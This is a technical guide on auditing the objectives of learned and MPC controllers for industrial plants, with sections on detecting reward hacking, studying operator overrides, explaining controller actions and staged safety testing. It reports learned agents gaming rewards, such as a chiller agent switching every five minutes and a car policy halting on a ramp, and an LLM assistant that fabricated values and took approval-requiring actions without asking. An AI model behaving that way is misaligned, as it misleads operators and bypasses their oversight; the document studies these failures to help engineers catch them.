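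An agent trained with a standard algorithm, DMPO, learned to turn the chillers on and off every five minutes. At that rate, the two chillers together would start 12 times an hour and reach a limit of six starts a day in half an hour. Wong and colleagues note that such cycling damages chillers. It also wastes electricity, because every start takes extra energy.

The DMPO agent was compared with a hierarchical agent, whose high-level part turns chillers on and off, then hands over to a low-level part for between five minutes and four hours. The low-level part adjusts only the water temperature. The hierarchical agent ran each chiller for a few hours at a time. Over 20 test runs, it used 10% less energy than the DMPO agent and 17% less than a rule-based controller, yet the DMPO agent had the higher task reward.

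This is because the weights allow the balance term to reach 30, while the power term can't exceed 4 even if the plant uses no electricity.

| Split of running time | Balance term |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.7 |
| 75/25 | 10.5 |
| 60/40 | 25.9 |
| 50/50 | 30 |

Moving from a 90/10 split to an equal one earns about 29 points per step, seven times the most that saving power can earn. Those points also offset the penalty for 3.8 °F of overheating. The reward's band ends at 57 °F, so the reward would favour an equal split even at 60.8 °F, which is above the plant's real limit of 60 °F.

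The reward also used the wrong time scale. The operators wanted equal use over a long period, but the reward gave points for it from the first ten minutes. The hierarchical agent ran one chiller for the first four hours and received no points for balance. A controller that alternated between chillers at every step would have collected nearly 1,400 points over the same 48 steps, and the power term could have offset at most 192 of them.

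Wong and colleagues found the weights with a grid search and report choosing them because they "promoted chiller switching with DMPO". The trained agent did switch chillers, though only in simulation, on the model of Chervonyi and colleagues. The arithmetic requires only the printed reward, so an auditor could have done it before anyone trained an agent.

### Telling a wrong objective from failed training

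A controller can also behave badly because it never learned to do what the objective rewards. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, shows how similar this can look to a wrongly specified objective. In the tool's small grid world, users can set a reward for falling into a pit, and seeking the pit becomes the best policy once that reward passes 7.774. With a reward of 5, a poorly trained agent headed for the pit even though the best policy avoided it. With a reward of 20, the pit was the best choice, and the agent learned to seek it in all ten training runs. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the first case was at first mistaken for reward hacking.

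An engineer can usually tell a wrong objective from failed training by using the controller's own reward to score the behaviour that people want. If that behaviour scores lower than what the controller does, the objective is wrong, as it was for the two chillers. If it scores higher, the training failed.

Wong and colleagues' study also includes an example of failed training. A third learned controller, which could change the chillers only once an hour, at times turned both off, and the building became too warm. The reward subtracts 25 points per step when this happens and adds at most 4 for the electricity saved, so correcting the reward would be the wrong response.

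Repeated training runs also help distinguish a wrongly specified objective from failed training. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports training each of three algorithms 50 times on a simulated industrial process. Two of them either solved the task or failed badly, depending on the random starting point. One failed run drove the output to 100 when the setpoint was 70. If a fault appears in only some runs, and the reward is low whenever it appears, the cause is probably the training rather than the objective.

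### Calculating ranges and extremes

**The first test is to calculate how large each term can get.** This is easy but needs some care. In the process that Gu and colleagues simulate, the controller has to hold an output at its setpoint while limiting energy consumption and fatigue. The squared error can reach about 4,900, and consumption about 400. They divide the error by 10 before squaring it and multiply consumption by 0.005, which reduces these maximums to about 49 and 2. They describe consumption and fatigue as "tie-breakers".

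Near the setpoint, however, an error of 5 units adds only 0.25 to the cost, as much as 50 units of consumption. The controller would therefore allow that error if doing so cut consumption by more than an eighth. An auditor should calculate each range twice, once over all possible conditions and once over normal operation.

**The second test is to optimise each term alone.** For the chillers, optimising only the balance term leads to switching at every step, and optimising only the power term leads to switching everything off. Gu and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that a reward with only consumption and fatigue encourages inaction, while one with only the squared error encourages violent swings between extremes. Such a result doesn't by itself show that the full reward is wrong, because other terms are supposed to prevent the extremes. The engineer should write down which term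 prevents each extreme and use the terms' ranges to check that it can. In the chiller reward, only the energy lost in starting discourages rapid switching, and it counts through a term that never exceeds 4.

This test is good at exposing proxies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites a racing agent that earned reward for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same few targets without finishing the lap. Equal running hours are likewise a means of reducing wear, and a controller can achieve them without reducing wear.

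Training a controller with and without a single reward term shows what that term contributes. *Reinforcement Learning for Synchronised Flow Control in a Dual-Gate Resin Infusion System* (2025) did this for a process that fills a mould from two sides. When rewarded only for symmetrical filling, the controller advanced the resin row by row. Adding a penalty based on the centre of the resin front produced a more adaptive strategy.

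### Sweeping weights and capability

The third test is to raise each weight in steps, as in the search for switch points, and look for sudden changes in behaviour. In the simulated house of Liebeskind and colleagues, not heating at all scores best on the objective when the weight on discomfort is low. The MPC controller started heating at a weight between 0.0702 and 0.107 (0.28 to 0.43 kWh per degree-hour). The learned controllers started at lower weights, so the engineer has to run the test on the controller the plant will use.

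A jump isn't a fault in itself, but the approved weight shouldn't lie close to one that removes a goal from the controller's decisions.

Sudden changes can also occur while the reward's weights stay the same. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy's neural network. In one task, the policy controls a car that has to join a highway from a ramp. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Policies with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp for good. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car's commute became extremely long. Four of the nine faulty rewards produced such a sudden change.

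Longer training, more precise actions and better observations also lowered the intended score in some tasks. In a plant, a larger network or a shorter control interval might therefore expose a fault that has been in the reward for years. The sweep should include the vendor's planned upgrades.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect faulty policies automatically, by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored three detectors on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%. Each detector reached at least 88% on its best task but fell below 60% on another. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies. Unusual actions are worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that a policy is sound.

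### Asking engineers to rank recorded days

The fourth test asks engineers which of two recorded days they would rather have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of recorded runs with the ranking that the reward gives:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

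$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a maintenance engineer ranks four half-days of the two-chiller plant, all with the temperature inside the band. The ranking is invented. The points are undiscounted averages per step for balance and the number of chillers.

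| Half-day | Points per step | Reward's rank | Engineer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch, after six hours | 8.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chiller 1 throughout | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both chillers throughout | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A switch every five minutes | 29.6 | 1 | 4 |

The power term differs too little between these half-days to change the reward's order. The two rankings agree on two of the six pairs and disagree on four, so the coefficient is −0.33. The engineer learned this without any training runs. Three of the four disputed pairs involve the half-day of constant switching, which shows where the problem is.

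All the recorded runs should start from similar conditions, because otherwise a run on a mild day will score better than one on a hot day whatever the controller does. Muslimani and colleagues prove that with a shared starting point, a common kind of training bonus (potential-based shaping) doesn't affect the coefficient. The runs also have to differ in behaviour. If they all came from the old controller, none would have included a chiller switching every five minutes, and the coefficient might have looked excellent. Muslimani and colleagues used runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test world, coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200.

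Eleven people who work with RL tested the coefficient by choosing the better of two reward formulas for an agent that looks for food and water on a four-by-four grid. With only the formulas, they picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% when they also had a chart of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study assumed a perfectly consistent expert.

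A year later, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, guided by a person's preferences. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments in one group and 50 in the other.

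The practitioners in the second study could change only the weights, and the researchers assumed that the eight terms were sufficient. In a plant, that assumption may not hold. If no set of weights brings the coefficient close to 1, a term is probably missing or measures the wrong thing, though an engineer who ranks inconsistently would produce the same result.

### Checking outcomes that the reward leaves out

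*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real measures of a task separately from the training reward. For a plant, these include starts, repairs, complaints and rejected product. The fifth test checks whether these measures improve when the reward does.

Data from the old controller can't show whether the objective is wrongly specified. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended one under some base policy, such as the existing controller. Designers choose the proxy because of this correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the intended reward than the base policy did. The table gives the median intended reward in three of their simulations. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

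| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised for the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Same, with actions kept close to the base policy | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Same, with states and actions kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

The proxies correlated with the intended reward in every simulation until the policy started to exploit them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

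An objective of equal running hours across chillers could easily pass a check against old maintenance records. If the old controller changed chillers once a week, the years with the most equal hours may well have had the fewest repairs. That correlation would no longer hold once a new controller equalized the hours in a different way. An auditor therefore has to repeat the comparison on data from the new controller, first in simulation and then in the plant.

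Repairs may take years to show up in the records, so auditors have to use faster measures as proxies. Wong and colleagues used the average time a chiller stays off before restarting, which is not part of their reward. If the chiller switches constantly, this average is very low within a day. Once auditors have ruled out other causes, such as an old machine or a hot summer, a worse result on such a measure is evidence that the objective is wrongly specified, even if the reward has risen.

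### Studying operator overrides

The sixth test is to look for a pattern in the cases where operators overruled the controller. Each case lets the auditor compare the controller's choice with the operator's. Suppose operators overruled a chiller controller 40 times in a month, and in 31 of those cases they blocked it from restarting a chiller within half an hour of a stop. The objective probably penalizes quick restarts too little. If the 40 cases had nothing in common, the auditor would learn little about the objective.

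For each case, the engineer should calculate the controller's score for the operator's action and compare it with the score for the controller's own action. If the operator's action scores slightly lower, a weight may be wrong. If the two scores are the same, the operator is responding to something that the reward doesn't measure, or to something that isn't true.

Operator overrides are biased evidence of a wrongly specified objective. Some operators intervene out of habit, and others don't intervene because they lack the authority or have stopped watching. The log should record the operator's reason for each override and the hours in which an override was possible, so that hours when nobody could intervene don't count as approval. Operators also notice a warm room sooner than a worn bearing, so this test is better at finding errors in how the objective treats service than in how it treats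 wear.

### Choosing a repair

**Adding a reward term** is the obvious way to fix a missing goal. For the chillers, the term might be a penalty for each start. With a 30-point penalty, switching at every step would no longer be worthwhile, but one early switch could still earn hundreds of points for balance, so a controller would gain from switching several times in the first hour. Wong and colleagues tried penalizing frequent cycling and found that the agents then struggled to learn anything useful.

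*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* bases its charge for each compressor start on a compressor price of about €2,000 and a rated life of about 150,000 starts. It adds a surcharge for starts less than four steps apart.

Changing an existing term can work better than adding one. If the running hours came from the chillers' real hour meters instead of starting at zero, two chillers with 1,000 and 1,200 hours would earn 29.1 of the 30 points for balance. A few hours' difference would barely change the score, so the incentive to switch rapidly would disappear. But if the owner installed a new chiller next to one with 5,000 hours, the same term would push the controller to run the new one almost continuously.

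A constraint can force a chiller to run for at least three hours after each start. It takes effect immediately, and the auditor can verify it without understanding the policy. It doesn't correct the objective, though. A reward that favors switching will still push the controller to switch as soon as the three hours are up, and when the load drops, the minimum run time can keep an unneeded chiller running. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. That shift is often still worthwhile for a plant, as it was for BCOOLER. The constraint should act outside the policy. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that controllers that act directly on equipment keep a separate constraint layer anyway, and that moving its limits into the reward changes what the agent learns but doesn't make the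 layer unnecessary.

**A slower decision layer** gave Wong and colleagues their best result. The hierarchical agent used the same reward terms as the DMPO agent, divided between its two parts, and behaved much better. But its high-level part could still change the chillers at every step, and constant switching would have earned more reward, though the agent apparently didn't learn to do this. Given the results of Pan and colleagues, it might with a larger network or longer training, so the engineer should also fix a minimum interval between changes. However, a controller that can act only once an hour may take up to an hour to replace a failed chiller.

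**A narrower range of actions** leaves the controller less room to exploit a fault in its objective. Gu and colleagues used a learned agent only to find good values for two of the three settings. They then fixed those values and let an ordinary PID controller handle the third setting. This combination scored −203 over a test run, about the same as the best learned agent and much better than the −292 of a PID controller with neutral settings. It also avoided the learned agents' failed runs. But both fixed values lay at the very edge of the permitted range and came from a single setpoint. If the objective had been wrong, fixing these values would have made the error permanent.

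Limiting each action also doesn't limit where the plant ends up. In the insulin simulation, a policy whose actions stayed close to the base policy's gave slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore restrict the states that the policy visits as well. They prove that the gain in intended reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, is at least

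$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gain in the proxy, also in standard deviations, $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the old ones. With $r=0.8$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the intended reward improves by at least 0.5. With $\chi^2=4$, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The bound doesn't cover a policy that does things the old controller never did, such as switching every five minutes.

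This restriction beat the base policy in all three simulations in the table. But the reported results use the strength of restriction that worked best on the intended reward, and a plant engineer can't measure that reward directly. The restriction also rules out good policies that are very different from the old controller. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the intended reward scored −2.65, far above the restricted policy's −11.17.

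### When every test comes back clean

A fault in the objective can stay hidden until normal operation leads the controller to it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a small region in which its reward was falsely high. The region was hard to find by chance, but a standard algorithm consistently learned to exploit it once the arm's target lay there. A test with targets elsewhere could have missed the fault. The equivalent in a plant might be a faulty sensor that gives falsely good readings only at high flow, so a test run at low flow would miss it.

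The tests also depend on what the people running them know. If neither the engineers who rank the days nor the managers who fill in the register know that quick restarts damage a seal, the rankings will agree with a reward that ignores the damage. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark for industrial control, calls it notoriously difficult to design a reward without loopholes, especially for people without deep knowledge of the process. Somebody who repairs the machines should therefore take part in the ranking.

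A result that shows no fault applies only to the version of the controller and the range of conditions tested. The engineer should repeat the range calculation after any change to the reward or its scaling, and the sweep after any change to the network, the training or the control interval. The comparison with starts, repairs and complaints should continue as long as the controller runs, since a new season or product can take the plant into states no earlier test covered.

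## Presenting explanations to operators and testing them

An operator who can't explain a controller's action may switch off a controller that is working well, or keep trusting one that has gone wrong. Good explanations make both mistakes less likely, and plant staff can test whether the explanations they use do so.

### Why operators switch controllers off, or fail to

The air separation plant described earlier had a serious accident because its operators trusted the controller for too long. According to *Shadow operator*, an engineer recalibrated an important sensor during an automatic load change and left it reading about 2.6% too low. The controller acted on the false reading, and the operators on duty didn't recognise that its moves were wrong. They switched it off only when an alarm warned of a nitrogen blockage, then adjusted the plant too slowly by hand, and the blockage got worse.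 The accident lasted six hours, and impure oxygen disrupted the steelworks that the plant supplies.

Operators often make the opposite mistake and distrust a correct trade-off. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a paper machine that uses steam to control the paper's moisture at two points. When the steam pressure for the second point reaches its limit, separate control loops keep the first moisture on target and leave the second too high. An MPC controller instead dries the paper below its target moisture at the first point to bring the second closer to target. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to single loops. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may turn MPC off each time they don't understand it, sometimes for the rest of the shift, or leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

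The reason for a move may also lie outside the operator's part of the plant. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, give the example of an upstream operator who sees a move that the controller made because of downstream variables.

Figures on how often operators switch off advanced controllers are scarce and old. Oil & Gas Journal's undated *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey in which the controllers ran 86% of the time and a study of ethylene plants in which they ran 77% of the time, which means they were off for the equivalent of about 84 days a year. These figures don't show who switched the controllers off or why, and some of the time off may have been for maintenance. Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) noted in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*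 that few studies had measured the difficulties operators have with MPC.

Uptime also doesn't capture a common kind of override. In *Switching off*, Howard Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, recalls a refinery where the operators had gradually tightened most of the controllers' limits until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. A controller in this state still counts as running, so a plant that wants to know its override rate should log every limit change as well as every switch-off.

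Boder gives other reasons why controllers are switched off, including a missing limit, a model that no longer fits the plant, a shift that missed the training, and operators who prefer to run the unit themselves. A better explanation would help with some of these, but if the model is wrong, switching the controller off may be the right decision.

### What the operator needs to see

In the air separation plant, an operator who changes the oxygen load by 5% by hand makes 80 to 100 adjustments in 20 minutes, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. There is no time to read a paragraph between them. The operator's screen should therefore explain an action in four short lines:

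- what the controller is doing
- which limit led to the action, and whether that limit is hard or soft
- which goal pays for it, and how much, in physical units
- what would change the action

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predictions and highlighting the limits. On the paper machine, this display would show the steam pressure at its limit. From the third line, operators would also learn that the paper is too dry at the first point so that it can be closer to target at the second, which is the part they misread.

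The screen should also mark any input that someone has just recalibrated or replaced. In the nitrogen accident, a faithful explanation would have repeated the false reading, because the controller acted on it. A note that the sensor had been changed a few minutes earlier would have been more useful than any shadow price.

Engineers need much more detail. Their view should include the shadow prices, the action's value for each goal, the forecasts, recent prediction errors, and the limits that the controller has abandoned or operators have tightened.

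Operators need more than the engineer's view to understand a controller's decisions. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, distinguish access to a model from understanding it. Someone who can inspect the objective, the limits and the shadow prices has access, but may still not know why the model rejected a plausible alternative or whether the trade-off was reasonable. They point out that shadow prices are useful to analysts who know linear programming but mean little to a nurse who questions a shift assignment. They also expect the same operator to need different explanations at different times, such as a summary during routine operation and details of the limits during a failure. The paper calls for research and reports no experiments.

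Explanations on the screen should not distract the operator from alarms. The controller in *Shadow operator* recalculates every 30 seconds and sets ten variables, so it can make up to 1,200 moves an hour. If each move produced a message, the operator could easily miss a real alarm. Explanations should therefore appear silently, need no acknowledgement and stay in one fixed place, and alarms should be reserved for events that require the operator to act.

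### One chiller start, explained to three readers

The table explains, for each reader, the decision to start the second chiller at 2 p.m. in the cooling plant described earlier. The forecast figures, the count of starts and the approval date are invented.

| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Operator | Starting chiller 2. Without it, the warmest room would pass 25 °C by 16:00 (comfort limit, not a safety limit). This uses 80 kWh and the third of today's six starts. The controller would wait if the forecast cooling load were 10% lower. |
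| Engineer | Starting costs 13 (5 for the start and 8 for electricity) and avoids a charge of 30 for 1.5 degree-hours of warmth. Waiting would be cheaper if it caused less than 0.65 degree-hours of warmth, if the charge for warmth were below 8.67 per degree-hour, or if the charge for a start were above 22. Yesterday's load forecast was 4% too high. |
| Auditor | The controller used charges of 0.10 per kWh, 20 per degree-hour and 5 per start, as approved on 3 March. The comfort limit is soft. This was the third start of the day, and the maintenance manager's limit is six. The operator could have blocked the start and did not. |

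The operator's version leaves out the charges because the operator can't change them during a shift. It includes the forecast because the operator may know of something that would change it, such as a cancelled conference in the building. If the 10% figure comes from solving the problem again with a lower load, the engineer should be able to open that calculation. All three versions should draw on the same stored results so they can't contradict each other.

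### A test for the plant's own operators

The test needs a simulator and operators from every shift. Ranjan and Kaisare describe a suitable setup, a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator, ordinary control loops and an MPC controller above them. Engineers can introduce faults, and the software records every keystroke and mouse movement. Each operator should work through some situations with the explanation and others without it, with the two sets swapped for a second group. The trends, limits and alarms on the screen should be the same in both conditions, so that the test measures the effect of the explanation and not of other differences between the screens.

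Asking operators to **predict the next action** tests whether they have learned how the controller behaves. *xSRL* (2024), which explains learned controllers with a focus on safety, tested participants this way, using the states with the highest estimated risk. An explanation that includes the next action would make the question trivial, so operators should study explanations of past decisions and then predict new ones. Their scores should also be compared with a baseline, because if the controller changes the number of chillers in one step out of 20, an operator who always answers "no change" will be right 95% of the time.

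**Spotting a wrong weight** tests whether operators can recognise a bad trade-off. The engineer changes one weight in about half the runs, and the operators say whether the balance is right and, if not, which goal gets too much or too little weight. The change has to pass a switch point, or nobody could notice it. In the earlier cooling plant example, raising the charge per start from 5 to 8 would be enough, but raising it to 7 would not. The engineer should also count false alarms, because an operator who says the balance is wrong in every run will catch every wrong weight.

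**Deciding when to override** is the most important part of the test. Operators first write down what they would do, then see the controller's action, with or without the explanation, and make a final decision. The faults should include a wrong model, badly coordinated moves and a false sensor reading, the three kinds that *Shadow operator* uses in its training. Nine of the controller's ten modes in that training are faulty, which is good practice in finding faults, but a test of reliance needs mostly correct actions because operators who expect a fault every time will learn to override everything.

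*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of interfaces for people who watch for attacks on drones, measures reliance with two ratios. For the plant, they would be

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the operator changed to the right decision}}{\text{cases where the operator was wrong at first and the controller was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the operator kept the right decision}}{\text{cases where the operator was right at first and the controller was wrong}}$$

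RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. A good explanation raises at least one of them without lowering the other. Here is an invented result:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller right, operator wrong at first: changed to the right decision | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Controller wrong, operator right at first: kept the right decision | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

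RAIR rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and RSR falls from 0.80 to 0.50. With the explanation, the operators make 30 fewer needless overrides but accept six more faulty actions (ten instead of four). They make 24 more correct decisions in total, so the explanation would look like a success if accuracy were the only measure. But it does more harm than good if a missed fault is more than five times as harmful as a needless override. A needless override may waste some electricity for an hour, while a missed fault can cause a six-hour accident. The plant should therefore decide, before seeing the results, how large a fall in RSR it would accept.

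The engineer should also record how long each decision takes and how long the operator takes to intervene after a fault. *Shadow operator* tested two novices on three load changes with deliberate faults. The shortest delay between a fault and the operator's takeover was 114 seconds, partly because the plant responds slowly and the effects take time to appear. The novice who had trained with the program took over sooner than the one who had trained with the chief operator. With only one person in each group, the difference could be due to the people rather than the training.

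A plant with a small staff will also get an imprecise result. If ten operators each face two faulty actions and catch half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%, and it is wider if some operators are much better than others. The plant shouldn't treat one afternoon's result as proof, but it can add more faulty situations over several training days.

### What ratings miss

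Asking operators whether an explanation is clear takes much less work than this test. Their ratings can show that a text is confusing or a screen is too crowded, but not whether the explanation improves their decisions.

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers used an assistant in two simulated traffic situations. They rated its output easy to understand, with an average of 4.1 out of 5, but gave a median rating of only 2 for whether it would change their decision. They may have been right to keep their decisions, but the ratings can't show this without a comparison with the correct decisions.

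People's ratings can also favour the wrong explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out what a learned agent was trying to achieve, a task similar to spotting a wrong weight on one of a controller's goals.

| Explanation method | What it explains | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | Long-term behaviour | 53.0% |
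| TRD Summarisation | Long-term behaviour | 34.9% |
| Optimal Action Description | Next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | Next action | 22.5% |

TRD Summarisation had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest user ratings in every category. A team that chose by ratings would have preferred to it either of the two methods whose users did little better than chance. Participants were also overconfident. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only four questions per method, but the accuracy ranking still suggests that explanations of single actions do little to reveal a wrong objective. Operators checking for a wrong weight should therefore see a whole day's behaviour or some alternatives, as in the robot study by Sukkerd and colleagues. Expert ratings, like those for Hierarchical Causal Abduction, have the same weakness as user ratings, since nobody had to make a decision.

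Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The critique also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

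*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. Explanations improved their performance, understanding and trust without adding mental effort, and the researchers found no evidence of over-reliance. The format made no difference. The researchers note that their explanations were true to the system, which may partly explain the increase in trust. Explanations that are sometimes wrong might have a very different effect.

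Trials can measure these outcomes separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see either explanations of an agent in a computer game or no explanations. It set separate hypotheses for how well they recognised the causes of the agent's failures, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted it and how hard they had to think. But the participants were recruited through an online platform. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a setting closer to a real plant, a simulated control room for formaldehyde production. It split 92 people into four groups with different combinations of alarm management, on-screen procedures and AI support. Most were engineering students, and their average age was 25. None of these experiments tested whether experienced plant operators can judge a controller's trade-offs, so a plant still needs to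 run its own test.

If the test shows over-reliance, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. An operator can't answer that question for 1,200 moves an hour, so the plant should ask it only about actions that are hard to reverse.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the results of a calculation into readable text, as in Hierarchical Causal Abduction and TalkToAgent. This carries a risk, because earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking the reasoning. The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, which in a control room might mean showing the longer text when an operator is about to switch the controller off. In *Show Me How* (2025), novices seemed to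 rely too much on a language model's explanations, while people who knew about the models' weaknesses were more cautious. The study didn't measure over-reliance directly, but briefing operators on these weaknesses is an easy precaution.

Numbers are a particular danger because operators act on them. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for the control room of an electricity grid and tested it on a model of the Greek network. The language model chooses which analysis to run, but it isn't allowed to write any numbers. A separate program, the governance layer, works as follows:

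1. It checks each requested analysis and asks the operator to approve any that would have side effects.
2. It passes the results to the language model as numbered facts, each with a value, variable, unit, time and source.
3. The language model writes its answer with references such as F1 in place of numbers.
4. The layer replaces each reference with the stored value. If the answer contains a number that the language model wrote itself, the layer withholds it and shows a standard text instead.

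Mylonas and colleagues compared 354 runs. With the layer in place, the results supported the numbers in all 199 answers they checked. Without it, the results supported the numbers in only 107 of the same language model's 273 answers (39.2%). The model without the layer also made up values in 30 runs where the data were missing, and without asking, it carried out all 45 actions that required approval.

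The 39.2% comes from removing the whole layer, including the numbered facts and the approval step. When the researchers removed only the summaries of the results and the final check on the text, 93.2% of the answers on numerical tasks were still supported. The comparison without the layer also used only one fairly small 12-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes. The researchers tested three other models with the layer, and every number was supported with those too.

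A real, traceable number can still mislead if it doesn't answer the question asked. In the main test, the assistant chose the wrong data or settings in 11 of 310 ordinary requests. In one case, it answered a question about the next day's load with the generation forecast. The assistant prints the name, time and source beside each value so that an operator can notice such a mistake. No operators took part in the test, but Mylonas and colleagues plan a study to find out whether they would notice.

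Language models are at an early stage in building control as well. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none ready for industry now, three near-term and 63 suitable only for research. Only four had evidence from a pilot, and none reported sustained use in operation. They still think some limited uses deserve trials, including operator support based on the building's documents and advisory interfaces around physics-based controllers. They also cite a system whose recommendations varied between runs. If explanations vary in the same way, two operators could get different reasons for the same action, so the plant should store the exact text each one saw.

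These results support making every number in an explanation traceable to the controller's own calculation. The source can be a measurement, forecast, limit, weight or solver result, and the explanation should keep its name, unit and time. If a number comes from a further calculation, such as the 10% lower load in the chiller example, the explanation should link to that calculation. For a learned controller, the explanation should label any number that is an estimate.

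The same rule should cover the words that operators act on. The layer that Mylonas and colleagues built controls the numbers, but the language model still writes the sentences around them. It could give the right temperature and still call a comfort limit a safety limit, as the text from Hierarchical Causal Abduction did in the greenhouse. The words "hard", "soft", "comfort" and "safety" should come from the goal register, and the model shouldn't be able to change them.

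## Testing the controller's safety before and after it takes control

Evidence that a controller is safe comes from testing it in conditions where it could fail, starting where a failure would do no harm. A clear and faithful explanation of an action doesn't show that the action is safe. In the compressed-air study described earlier, SHAP showed that low pressure pushed the learned controller towards more output, which is the right direction. But it didn't show whether the controller would deliver enough air if the largest compressor tripped during a peak in demand. Bezold and colleagues write that such controllers need more research on rare and adversarial scenarios before anyone can fully endorse them for safety-critical systems.

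### Six stages

| Stage | Entry condition | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unit tests | Engineers have written down how the plant should respond to each action | Wrong or missing responses in the controller's model | How errors build up over hours |
| Simulation with a search for worst cases | The unit tests pass, and the simulator reproduces recent plant data | Combinations of load, weather and faults that break a limit | Anything the simulator leaves out |
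| Replay on logs | No unexplained breach remains from the simulation | Crashes on bad data, proposals outside the limits | What the plant would have done in response |
| Advisory mode | The replay is clean, and live data arrive on time | Missing limits, operators' objections | The effects of advice that nobody follows |
| Limited control in a clamped range | The fallback has worked in a test on the real plant | Real responses to the controller's own actions | Behaviour outside the range |
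| Full supervisory control with automatic fallback | Every goal stayed within its agreed range under limited control | Seasonal effects and slow wear | Hazards rarer than the record is long |

The engineer and the plant's managers should agree on the entry condition for each stage before the previous stage starts, because a team that has spent months on a controller will be tempted to accept a borderline result. After a repair, the controller should return to the first stage, since the repair may have broken something that used to work.

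*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a similar route. This route adds hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real control hardware runs against a simulated plant, and starts live control on non-critical equipment.

### Testing the controller's model

BCOOLER, the learned chiller controller described earlier, compares candidate actions by using neural networks to predict their effects. In early versions, the predictions depended only on the plant's state, so BCOOLER couldn't use them to choose sensibly between actions. The networks' average error was still low, because the old rule-based controller had taken mostly the same actions throughout the training data.

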